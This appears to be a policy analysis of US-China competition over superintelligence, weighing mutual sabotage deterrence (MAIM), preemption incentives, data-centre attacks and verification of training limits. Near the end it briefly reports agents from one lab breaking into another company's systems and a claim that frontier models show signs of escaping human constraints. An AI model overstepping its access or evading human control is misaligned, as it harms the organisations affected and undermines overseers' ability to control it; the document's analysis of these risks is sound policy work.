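CNAS divides the arrival of AGI into four phases: both countries pursue it, one gets close, one has it while the other doesn't, and both have it. CNAS warns that the phases may blur together if AGI's arrival is hard to observe, so a government might wrongly think its rival is about to get AGI.

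One proposal is for the United States to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. China could make the same preparations against the United States.

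## Whether threats of sabotage would deter or provoke

If the United States and China each rehearsed ways to stop the other's AGI project, they would have the beginnings of MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect such preparations to keep both countries from trying to build superintelligence alone. Critics fear that these preparations could start the war they are meant to prevent.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* sets out the conditions a threat of sabotage must meet to deter a state from building superintelligence. There must be a red line that the state can't avoid crossing on the way. Rivals must be able to explain beforehand where the line is and to see when the state crosses it. They must have both the means and the will to respond. The response must harm the state more than superintelligence would benefit it, and the state's leaders must care about such harm.

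### Seeing the project in time

A government can sabotage only a project it knows about. AI Frontiers describes two ways a government could misjudge a rival's project. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, American officials might mistake the stockpile for a bid for superintelligence and order an attack. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a new model design that let China pull ahead without many of them.

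False alarms could outnumber real ones even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance in any year of being close to superintelligence, and analysts raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time when it is and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. Only about a third of their alarms would be real.

Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but better algorithms, model designs and training methods may matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. The newest models are also not public, so a rival that relied on Anthropic's public releases in November 2026 would have been two or three months out of date.

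China can monitor American AI projects more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones, because American laboratories have lax security, while leading Chinese companies have close ties to a government with few limits on its counter-intelligence work. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false information to make its progress look slower. A spy who learns whether a project is dangerous may also learn how to copy it, so the target can't easily tell monitoring from theft.

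Inspections would help states see what their rivals are developing, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs a credible threat to get inspections but can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't see. The state could instead threaten things it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but that would be a much more aggressive policy.

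Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They are right that spies would make the same mistakes without MAIM, but those mistakes are more dangerous when a government has already prepared an attack.

### Whether both sides recognise the red line

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose an intelligence recursion as the red line, but it is hard to see where one begins, whereas a nuclear strike is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a "salami slicing" problem because if a country reaches that point in small steps, no single step looks serious enough to justify an attack.

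It is also easy to move from permitted to forbidden work. A model that is very good at programming is useful to a bank and probably for AI research too, and its owner can switch it from one to the other without building anything. A foreign government would have to judge a model's uses and capabilities from outside, when even developers can't reliably predict how capable their next model will be and often improve a model considerably after training it.

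In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis worries that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time at months to years. The speed affects how far a project would get before others acted. If analysts needed three months to confirm a recursion and leaders another month to decide, a project running at twice today's pace would make what is now eight months of progress in the meantime, and one running at ten times today's pace would make more than three years of it.

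Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a deterrent can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Delaney gives a similar example. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably intrude more often if it knew that no NATO country would.

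These examples show that a vague line can deter acts that clearly cross it. Everyone agrees that blacking out a country is an attack, but there is no such agreement about AI research, which governments and companies treat as a normal commercial activity. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinions to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

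So far, no government is known to have sabotaged an American AI company since Amodei said that recursive self-improvement had begun. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that people still direct the research, so nobody has crossed their line. But rivals may not share their view of the danger. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports suggest Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

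Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, thinks those experts are largely right. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. If so, a state may never face a single moment when it has to act or be dominated. That would make MAIM harder to operate but also less necessary.

### Why it pays to act early

MAD rewards patience. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calculates how much a nuclear power would have to gain from victory before a first strike was worthwhile:

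V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage the enemy does if the strike fails, and I is what the attacker loses by striking even if the strike succeeds. Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000. With a 10 per cent chance of success, victory would have to be worth at least 9,100 to justify the strike. With a 1 per cent chance, it would have to be worth at least 100,000. A country with missiles hidden at sea can therefore wait, because its rival has little reason to strike and the country could still retaliate if the rival did.

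If a rival's superintelligence obeys its owner and is as powerful as the paper assumes, nobody will be able to retaliate once it exists. Sabotage is therefore useful only before then, and it may become harder as the project gets closer to success.

An example with invented numbers shows what this does to a cautious government. It thinks there is an even chance that a rival's project is dangerous, and it will know for certain in six months. A rival's superintelligence would cost it 100. Sabotage costs 20, mostly because of the risk of war, and would have an 80 per cent chance of working today. The government's expected losses depend on how well sabotage would work after six months:

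| Chance that sabotage works in six months | Expected loss if it attacks now | Expected loss if it waits and attacks only a dangerous project |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30 | 20 |
| 60% | 30 | 30 |
| 40% | 30 | 40 |

The government should wait for better evidence if waiting doesn't reduce an attack's chance of success. If waiting will cut that chance to 40 per cent, the government should attack now, even though the project is as likely as not to be harmless. The rival can make the same calculation and might attack first to protect its project. AI Frontiers warns that each side's fear of being attacked could increase the other's in this way.

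Mazarr says that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. The Cold War was stable because neither side could carry out a successful first strike, while MAIM depends on both sides being able to. In a 2025 RAND commentary, he, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller predicted that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM is pre-emptive and think it is a mistake to judge it by the standards of retaliation. They argue that states will be tempted to strike early whatever anyone recommends, and that measures such as an agreed escalation ladder would make otherwise disorganised attacks more predictable.

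The table gives some support to their advice against protecting data centres from a great power. An early attack becomes attractive when a state expects to lose the chance to intervene, as it might if a rival started moving its chips underground. Mazarr, by contrast, wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect a first strike to succeed. This could be safer once the work was finished, but the years of construction would be dangerous, as they are when a country is building its first secure nuclear forces.

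How strongly a government feels this pressure depends on what it believes about AI. A RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the study's finding that an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages.

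The beliefs that would make a threat of sabotage credible would also make a government more likely to carry it out, which is a difficulty for supporters of MAIM. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, which leaves less reason to take extreme measures to stop a rival. But Karl Mueller writes in the same collection that leaders' beliefs will matter more than the facts. A government might attack to prevent a disarming strike that its rival could never have carried out.

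### What earlier attacks delayed

Governments have often tried to stop a rival from getting a dangerous technology, and the results are mixed:

| Attack | What it damaged | How long the delay lasted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Israel's raid on Osirak, 1981** | An unfinished Iraqi reactor | The reactor never ran, but the effect on an Iraqi bomb is disputed | Iraq began a larger, secret programme |
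| **Stuxnet, around 2010** | About 1,000 of some 9,000 Iranian centrifuges | Estimates range from a few months to two years | Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium |
| **Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025** | Iran's main enrichment sites and a uranium-processing site | Early American intelligence suggested months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years | Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors |

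The raid on Osirak destroyed a reactor that Iraq never rebuilt, but it encouraged Iraq to start another nuclear project that was harder to detect. Inspectors and French technicians had been able to visit the reactor, whereas the new project enriched uranium at sites that outsiders didn't know about. Thousands of people were working on it by 1991, when Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War allowed inspectors to find it and take it apart.

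Stuxnet was deniable, and Iran didn't go to war over it. However, MIRI stresses that even this successful attack reached only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have damaged. The operators noticed that machines were failing and replaced them.

The 2025 strikes damaged Iran's nuclear factories, but the attackers then knew less about the material than before, because inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In February 2026, eight months after those strikes, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again and attacked its nuclear sites again. The Iranian case, to which Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM, shows that a state can keep setting a rival back, but also that one round of attacks may not be enough.

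The targets in all three cases had no nuclear weapons, so the cases cannot show how China or the United States would react to a similar attack. There is also little sign of deterrence in them, because Iraq and Iran both continued their programmes after the damage. The attacks may have deterred some other governments from starting programmes, but such decisions would leave little evidence.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

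The 2026 war was the first test of what happens when a state bombs commercial data centres. Iran launched drones at American-owned sites in the Gulf the day after the war began, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and a facility in Bahrain. In July, Iran said it had also destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

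In mid-September, six months after the drone attacks, Amazon said it couldn't restart several of the sites (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). Some customers lost data permanently, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

This supports the claim that data centres are easy to damage. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites hypersonic missiles as a threat, but drones were enough to cause damage. The delay at each site also exceeds six months, Delaney's threshold for effective sabotage.

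But the attacks harmed Amazon's customers as a group much less than they harmed the buildings. Many customers moved their work to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). An AI developer with several data centres could also move its work, although it would be harder to find room for a training run that needed tens of thousands of chips in one place.

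The attacks may also have discouraged new construction. OpenAI had agreed to take a fifth of a planned five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi, but by September it hadn't signed a lease. Nobody has said publicly that the drones were the reason. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates began to consider putting data centres underground. Hendrycks and his co-authors advise against this kind of protection.

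Iran was retaliating against countries that had already attacked it, and it chose valuable American property within reach. It wasn't trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The attacks are therefore good evidence about how vulnerable data centres are, but poor evidence about whether China would attack one in Virginia during peacetime. They also show that AI infrastructure can become a target in a war over something else.

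### Whether sabotage would delay an AI project enough

AI projects are easier to stop than nuclear ones in that they depend on a fragile supply of chips, but harder in that a developer can keep copies of its models and software in many places. MIRI points out that developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. They would lose some work, but the attack wouldn't end the project.

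Wildeford and Delaney add that a developer could move to another data centre or spread its training over several. An attacker who wasn't confident of reaching enough of these sites couldn't credibly threaten denial. The RAND commentary expresses doubt that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

In war games that Abecassis took part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects slowed down, but neither stopped. He admits the sample is small, though Mueller's account of deterrence helps explain the result. Making an attack unlikely to succeed deters it only if the attack is also expensive, and some attacks on AI projects would cost very little, so a state may as well keep trying them.

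Suppose the United States would reach superintelligence in 12 months and China in 18. If Chinese sabotage delayed the American project by six months, the two countries would be level. If American sabotage then delayed the Chinese project by six months, the original gap would return, and both projects would finish six months later than they otherwise would have. This crude form of pacing would give safety researchers more time, but laboratories would spend much of their effort finding intruders and repairing damage.

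Losing a project may also be too small a penalty to deter a government. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a state ends up without its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. If so, a government loses little by going ahead and hoping to avoid sabotage. MIRI thinks rivals would therefore have to threaten wider harm, which would shift MAIM from denial to punishment and make escalation more likely.

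Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the proposal is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. It might also choose safer methods if rivals made clear that they were most likely to attack a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect a state to refuse every request for inspections and carry on under sabotage, but if one did, nobody could doubt its intentions.

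The first two effects are plausible. Clearer evidence of a rival's intentions would also be useful, but Hendrycks and Khoja say only that other states could then consider "sober next steps". Against a nuclear power, the remaining steps are the dangerous ones that the lower rungs of the escalation ladder were meant to make unnecessary.

Better algorithms weaken the threat further. MIRI's treaty drafters cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a developer that lost two-thirds of its chips could regain its old capability in a year without replacing any. Training one model also takes only a small part of a country's chips. On the figures given earlier, an attacker would have to destroy more than 98 per cent of China's chips to stop the country from training a model as large as most of the 2026 Claudes in about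 100 days.

Automated research makes a project depend more on chips, because the automated researchers run on them. A recursion would therefore be easier to disrupt than a single training run. But Parrack's figures for computing power and research speed imply that destroying half a laboratory's chips would slow its research by only about 30 per cent. Automation would also remove one warning sign that *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on, since a secret project would no longer need to recruit hundreds of leading scientists.

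### Whether the victim would back down

Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American threat of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks as proof that vague red lines work. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same threat, from the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason to doubt MAIM. If the threat has kept rivals from attacking the American power grid, it might also keep them from attacking American data centres. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination later to the risk of a nuclear war now.

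Whether a threat of sabotage deters or provokes depends on which side each government expects to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja think the state building superintelligence would be the aggressor, since a bid for total dominance can be considered an act of war. They see sabotage as a proportionate way to restore a balance. The RAND commentary calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". A company training a model in Texas would not think it was attacking anyone, and the American public would probably see a foreign attack on it as the start of the conflict. Both governments might believe they were only defending themselves, which would make it hard for either to back down.

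Delaney nevertheless thinks the United States would more likely than not give way. Few Americans regard global dominance through AI as a priority, while almost all would want to avoid a nuclear war. China might also make giving way easier by limiting its own AI in return. A president could then present the slowdown as a safety measure instead of a surrender. However, China has issued many "final warnings" that it didn't act on, so Washington might think it was bluffing. Politicians in either country could also accuse their leaders of giving in to blackmail.

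Secret sabotage can still stop a project, and secrecy lowers the risk of retaliation. But deterrence also needs assurance, and a victim that doesn't know who attacked it, or why, can't tell what would make the attacks stop. It might also blame the wrong country. Delaney notes that Russia has more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has less hope of competing, and an American government could easily retaliate against China for a Russian attack.

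The United States could also reject MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney describe a policy of threatening massive retaliation, protecting data centres and hiding how advanced its projects are. They admit that this is risky but don't think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. Some American officials might prefer it because it would preserve the chance of winning outright. MAIM therefore depends on the leading country leaving itself exposed when it has other options.

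Mazarr's alternative, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", starts with a promise by each country not to attack the other's AI projects. Because he doesn't expect either country to trust the promise alone, each would also invest enough in AI to avoid falling far behind, improve its intelligence about the other, and prepare its society for AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. This would be less provocative, but it works only if superintelligence arrives as gradually as he expects. If one country's AI suddenly began to improve much faster, its rivals could stop it only by breaking their promise. Hendrycks and Khoja think hidden and heavily protected projects would lead to panic.

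### An earlier and more visible trigger

MIRI agrees with Hendrycks and his co-authors that states can't be expected to accept whatever a rival builds. *Refining MAIM* proposes to keep deterrence but change what triggers a response. States would draw the line at producing advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres, rather than waiting for automated research. They would aim to prevent advanced AI development altogether, whereas MAIM aims to interrupt it near the end.

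This would solve several problems. Satellites can detect chip factories and large data centres, but not what happens inside a model. Construction takes years, so governments would have time to check their information and negotiate. An early mistake would also be less likely to be fatal. In the example above, the chance of successful sabotage would fall more slowly, and a government would have less reason to attack on poor evidence.

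However, the line would also cover much harmless work. The same chips run medical research and customer service, so a state that enforced the limit would give up many of the benefits of AI along with the danger. MIRI accepts this because it thinks superintelligence could kill everyone. A government that doesn't think so would find it easier to tell when a rival had crossed the line, since it could be confident that the rival had built a data centre. But it would be less willing to risk a war over one, and the rival would know that.

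An early trigger is more believable as part of an agreement than as one country's demand. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, states could use inspections to set earlier ones with a wider margin of safety.

Better algorithms would still shrink the margin, as they would with the limits in MIRI's draft treaty. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, states would have to cut the limit by two-thirds annually. Eventually it would apply to thousands of ordinary buildings that nobody could bomb and few satellites could identify.

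## Whether restraint can be verified and believed

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit AI training. Each would still have to convince the other that it wasn't secretly building something forbidden, and the country that was ahead would also have to convince the other that it wouldn't use its lead to dominate. Inspectors can help detect secret projects because they can examine existing chips and data centres, but they can't verify what a government will do with power it doesn't yet have.

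### What inspectors can check

A large training run needs thousands of chips, a building to hold them and a great deal of electricity. Here are rough figures for runs that last 100 days, assuming that Nvidia H100 chips work at 40 per cent of their top speed and draw 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling:

| Operations in the run | H100s needed | Power | American homes that use as much |
|---|---|---|---|
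| **10^26** (more than most of the 2026 Claudes used) | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | 33,000 |
| **10^24** (the most MIRI's draft treaty would allow) | 290 | 400 kilowatts | 330 |
| **10^22** (where the treaty's monitoring would begin) | 3 | 4 kilowatts | 3 |

Satellites and electricity records can reveal a site that draws 40 megawatts, although an aluminium smelter uses several times as much. The hardware for a training run at MIRI's upper limit would fit in an office building, and the hardware for one at the lower limit would fit in a garage. A treaty with low limits therefore has to depend on knowing where the chips are.

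Chips are fairly easy to count when they are made, because few factories make the best ones. Inspectors could compare the manufacturers' sales records with the serial numbers in each data centre. To find out what the chips had been used for, they could use a method that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would hand over a record of every declared run, and inspectors would check whether snapshots from a random sample of chips matched it. The sample can be small. If a developer used 1 per cent of its chips for a secret run, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

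Verification works only on chips that inspectors know about. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a country would have to prove both that its known AI systems are what it says they are and that it has no others. The second claim is much harder to prove. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by the equivalent of 1.3 million H100s, enough for about 45 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations. If China declared all its chips tomorrow, American officials would have no good way to tell whether the list was complete. Their uncertainty would shrink over the years as old chips wore out, provided inspectors tracked every new one from the factory.

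Inspectors would also have trouble telling permitted computing from forbidden computing. Pretraining connects thousands of chips with very fast links, so inspectors could recognise it partly from the wiring. But in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks much like serving customers. An operator could use a data centre approved for a chatbot to train its next model at night. Reading the code would help inspectors, but it would also show a rival how to build better AI. Devices built into the chips might one day enforce a limit without revealing the model. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that these could take "several years" to develop.

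Embedded evaluators, the first of Amodei's three steps, can see much that a chip inspector would miss. With an employee's access, they can ask why a job is running or read the plans for the next model. But they can do this only at companies that admit them, and neither government is likely to give the other's citizens such access. A foreign government would have to rely on the evaluators' published findings, and Anthropic has already redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

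Research on algorithms leaves the fewest traces. A few people running small experiments can find a better training method, and satellites cannot detect that work. For this reason, MIRI's proposed research ban relies on interviews and whistleblowers. Governments can also use spies, which doesn't require the other country's consent. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) covers both the checks a country can make alone and those that need the other side's consent.

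Individual checks don't have to be very reliable. If together they had a 20 per cent chance of exposing a secret project each month, they would have about a 93 per cent chance of exposing it within a year. Whether that is good enough depends on how long the project needs. A two-year project would almost certainly be exposed before it finished, but a two-month project would have a 64 per cent chance of staying hidden. Recursive self-improvement therefore makes verification harder by shortening the time a project needs, even if it doesn't make the project easier to hide.

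### When the leader offered to hold back

In June 1946, when the United States had the only atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to put them under international control. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onwards. The American officials and scientists who drafted an earlier version had concluded that inspection alone wouldn't work, because a country could divert material from a legitimate plant. Under their scheme, any national uranium plant would be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to work out what it was for. MIRI's proposed limits on chips and data centres follow similar reasoning.

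The plan failed largely because the two sides disagreed over whether controls or disarmament should come first. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, and no country would be able to veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first and settle the controls later. Each side was asking the other to become vulnerable first. The plan may have had no chance anyway, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb.

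An AI agreement would raise the same question of which side should act first. Washington would want to inspect Chinese data centres before lifting its chip controls, and Beijing would want the chips before allowing inspections.

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. Two months later, a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government against rushing to build a hydrogen bomb. Six members thought the United States should never build one and hoped other countries would follow its example. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge. The pledge needed no inspectors, because they thought the United States could probably detect another country's test, and it already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate.

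President Truman rejected the advice against developing the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a weapon that used some fusion in 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapons, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness and carried on. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and still caught up in time. Both could be right, because restraint might have failed to persuade Stalin but still put the United States at little disadvantage.

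Fermi and Rabi's reasoning is harder to apply to AI. A developer can test a model indoors, where foreign instruments will not detect it. And if superintelligence is as powerful as its proponents expect, the losing side may have no adequate way to retaliate.

In November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention then banned them for its members, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it but expanded its programme, hiding much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The West learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

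The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent for AI. The same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, much as the same chips can run a chatbot or train a forbidden model. It took a defector to expose the programme, 17 years after the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. American restraint wasn't believed, either. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, said he had thought the United States still had a secret programme until he toured its old sites in 1991.

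But the Soviet deception did the United States little harm. Nixon thought the country had little use for biological weapons because it could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so it could give them up without relying on Soviet compliance. A country that gave up superintelligence might be seriously harmed if a rival secretly built it.

Chinese experts may draw a different lesson from the Cold War. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

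### Promising not to exploit a lead

Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do if it kept building advanced AI and rivals feared the result. They want it to convince those rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival as countries, even if AI gave it the power to. This would limit how the United States used AI, but wouldn't require anybody to slow down development. The aim is to remove a rival's reason for a preventive attack. They think this is in America's own interest, because a war with another great power would be very damaging even if America won.

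The promise has to hold in a world where the United States is far more powerful than it is now, a difficulty Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. They also describe a type shift problem, which arises because governments change, and so do people who acquire great power. Beijing might trust one president and still worry about the next, or about the same president five years later.

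Their simplest model shows how much a promise would need behind it. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain V from dominating its rival, and breaking its word would cost it m. The promise holds only if

m ≥ V

Public opinion is unlikely to make m large enough. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they seemed to benefit, and a dominant country would have less reason to care what foreigners thought. (A promise to slow AI down might be easier to enforce at home. In an October poll that josefely quotes, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.)

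Spending heavily in advance doesn't help a government show that it will exercise restraint. When a state mobilises troops in a crisis, the expense is some evidence that it is serious, because a state that cared less might not bother. But a government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack, so it would be at least as willing to pay, and the payment wouldn't reveal which kind of government it was.

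A deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word is more promising. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if it tried to dominate anyone. In the model's terms, if domination were worth 500 and a good reputation 50, the chips would have to be worth at least 450. But AI might raise the value of domination to 5,000. A powerful enough United States might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to do so while attacking its rival, which would be harder than attacking the rival alone.

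Patell and Guest also discuss ways to make trampling impossible. AI systems might refuse to help with it, or weapons might work only after an enemy had attacked. They admit that these ideas are speculative. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a model that refused to design a weapon might still make discoveries that somebody else turned into one, or help build a successor that didn't refuse. A weapon that fires only in self-defence has to recognise an attack, so its owner could try to trigger it by faking one. A weapon that disables itself over foreign territory only has to detect its location, which is easier to check. In either case, the rival would have to be confident that the United States didn't also have a large stock of ordinary weapons.

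Some steps could start sooner. The government could ask that the written specifications for model behavior include respect for other countries' sovereignty. It could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. It could also give Congress more control. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can currently limit notice of a covert operation to eight senior members, and can extend that limit after 180 days. New laws would need careful wording. A 2014 bill would have required consultation over combat operations lasting more than a week, but an AI-assisted attack might be over in an hour and involve no soldiers.

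Patell and Guest don't think any one of these steps would be enough, and some could backfire. If the Pentagon published strict rules for AI-designed superweapons, Beijing might conclude that the Pentagon expected to have some soon. A promise of restraint is also more believable from a government with a reputation for it. The Trump administration maintained that it didn't need Congress's approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

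### Why uncertainty helps

Promises of restraint are most likely to work when rivals aren't sure they are in danger. Patell and Guest list three things a rival might doubt: whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to trample others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would lose 100 if it were trampled and 20 if it fought a preventive war that was certain to stop the American project. China would then attack if it put the chance of being trampled above 20 per cent.

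| | Chance that AI can give a decisive advantage | Chance that the US gets it | Chance that the US would use it | Overall danger | What promises must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China is sure about the technology** | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% | Cut the 80% to below 20% |
| **China is unsure** | 50% | 60% | 80% | 24% | Cut the 80% to below 67% |

The requirements in the upper row would be hard for any diplomat to meet, but a package of modest measures might be enough for those in the lower row. The promises also need to last only until the rival expects to catch up, perhaps a few years.

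This suggests that a government should start early, while its rivals still doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. If AI keeps improving quickly, Chinese leaders may become more confident that it is, and the measures that would have reassured them in the lower row will no longer be enough. But an early promise has to survive more changes of president.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

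In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats this modest accord as a starting point for wider cooperation. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and a centre at Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had helped make the two governments' discussion of AI more pragmatic.

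When Xi came to Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline, but Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other.

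Such a channel could still be useful before anybody settles those questions. If a swarm of American agents broke into Chinese computers, the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American official could call to explain that it was an accident. Chinese officials would have much the same reasons to believe or doubt that explanation as they would a promise of restraint.

The two governments used different names for the dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's new name for AI, and said that both sides had agreed to the term. China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). If official American documents use "super intelligence" for every kind of AI, it will be harder to write a treaty that limits superintelligence but not ordinary AI.

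The six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence a few days later. Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding", Basu reports, and it calls for outside evaluators. If those evaluators get real access, the accord could help Americans check on American companies, but it is not an international agreement and gives China no right to check anything.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also talked about superintelligence without going into what it meant. Trump gave no details of the guardrails, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

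The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

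Even a written agreement that weapons must wait for human approval would be very hard to verify. A foreign inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for permission. An officer who approves a thousand targets a day is in some sense involved in every decision, but may have checked hardly any of the targets. The agreement might still hold, because generals have their own reasons for wanting weapons to wait for orders. That makes it easier to keep than a limit on AI development, which would require each side to give up something it wants.

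Beijing talks about AI risk more readily than Trump does. Xi said in September that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China also called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

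Such statements are useful evidence, even though they are easy to make and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the leader to slow down. A Party journal is written mainly for Chinese officials, who would have to carry out any agreement, so it would be an odd place for a message meant only to mislead Americans.

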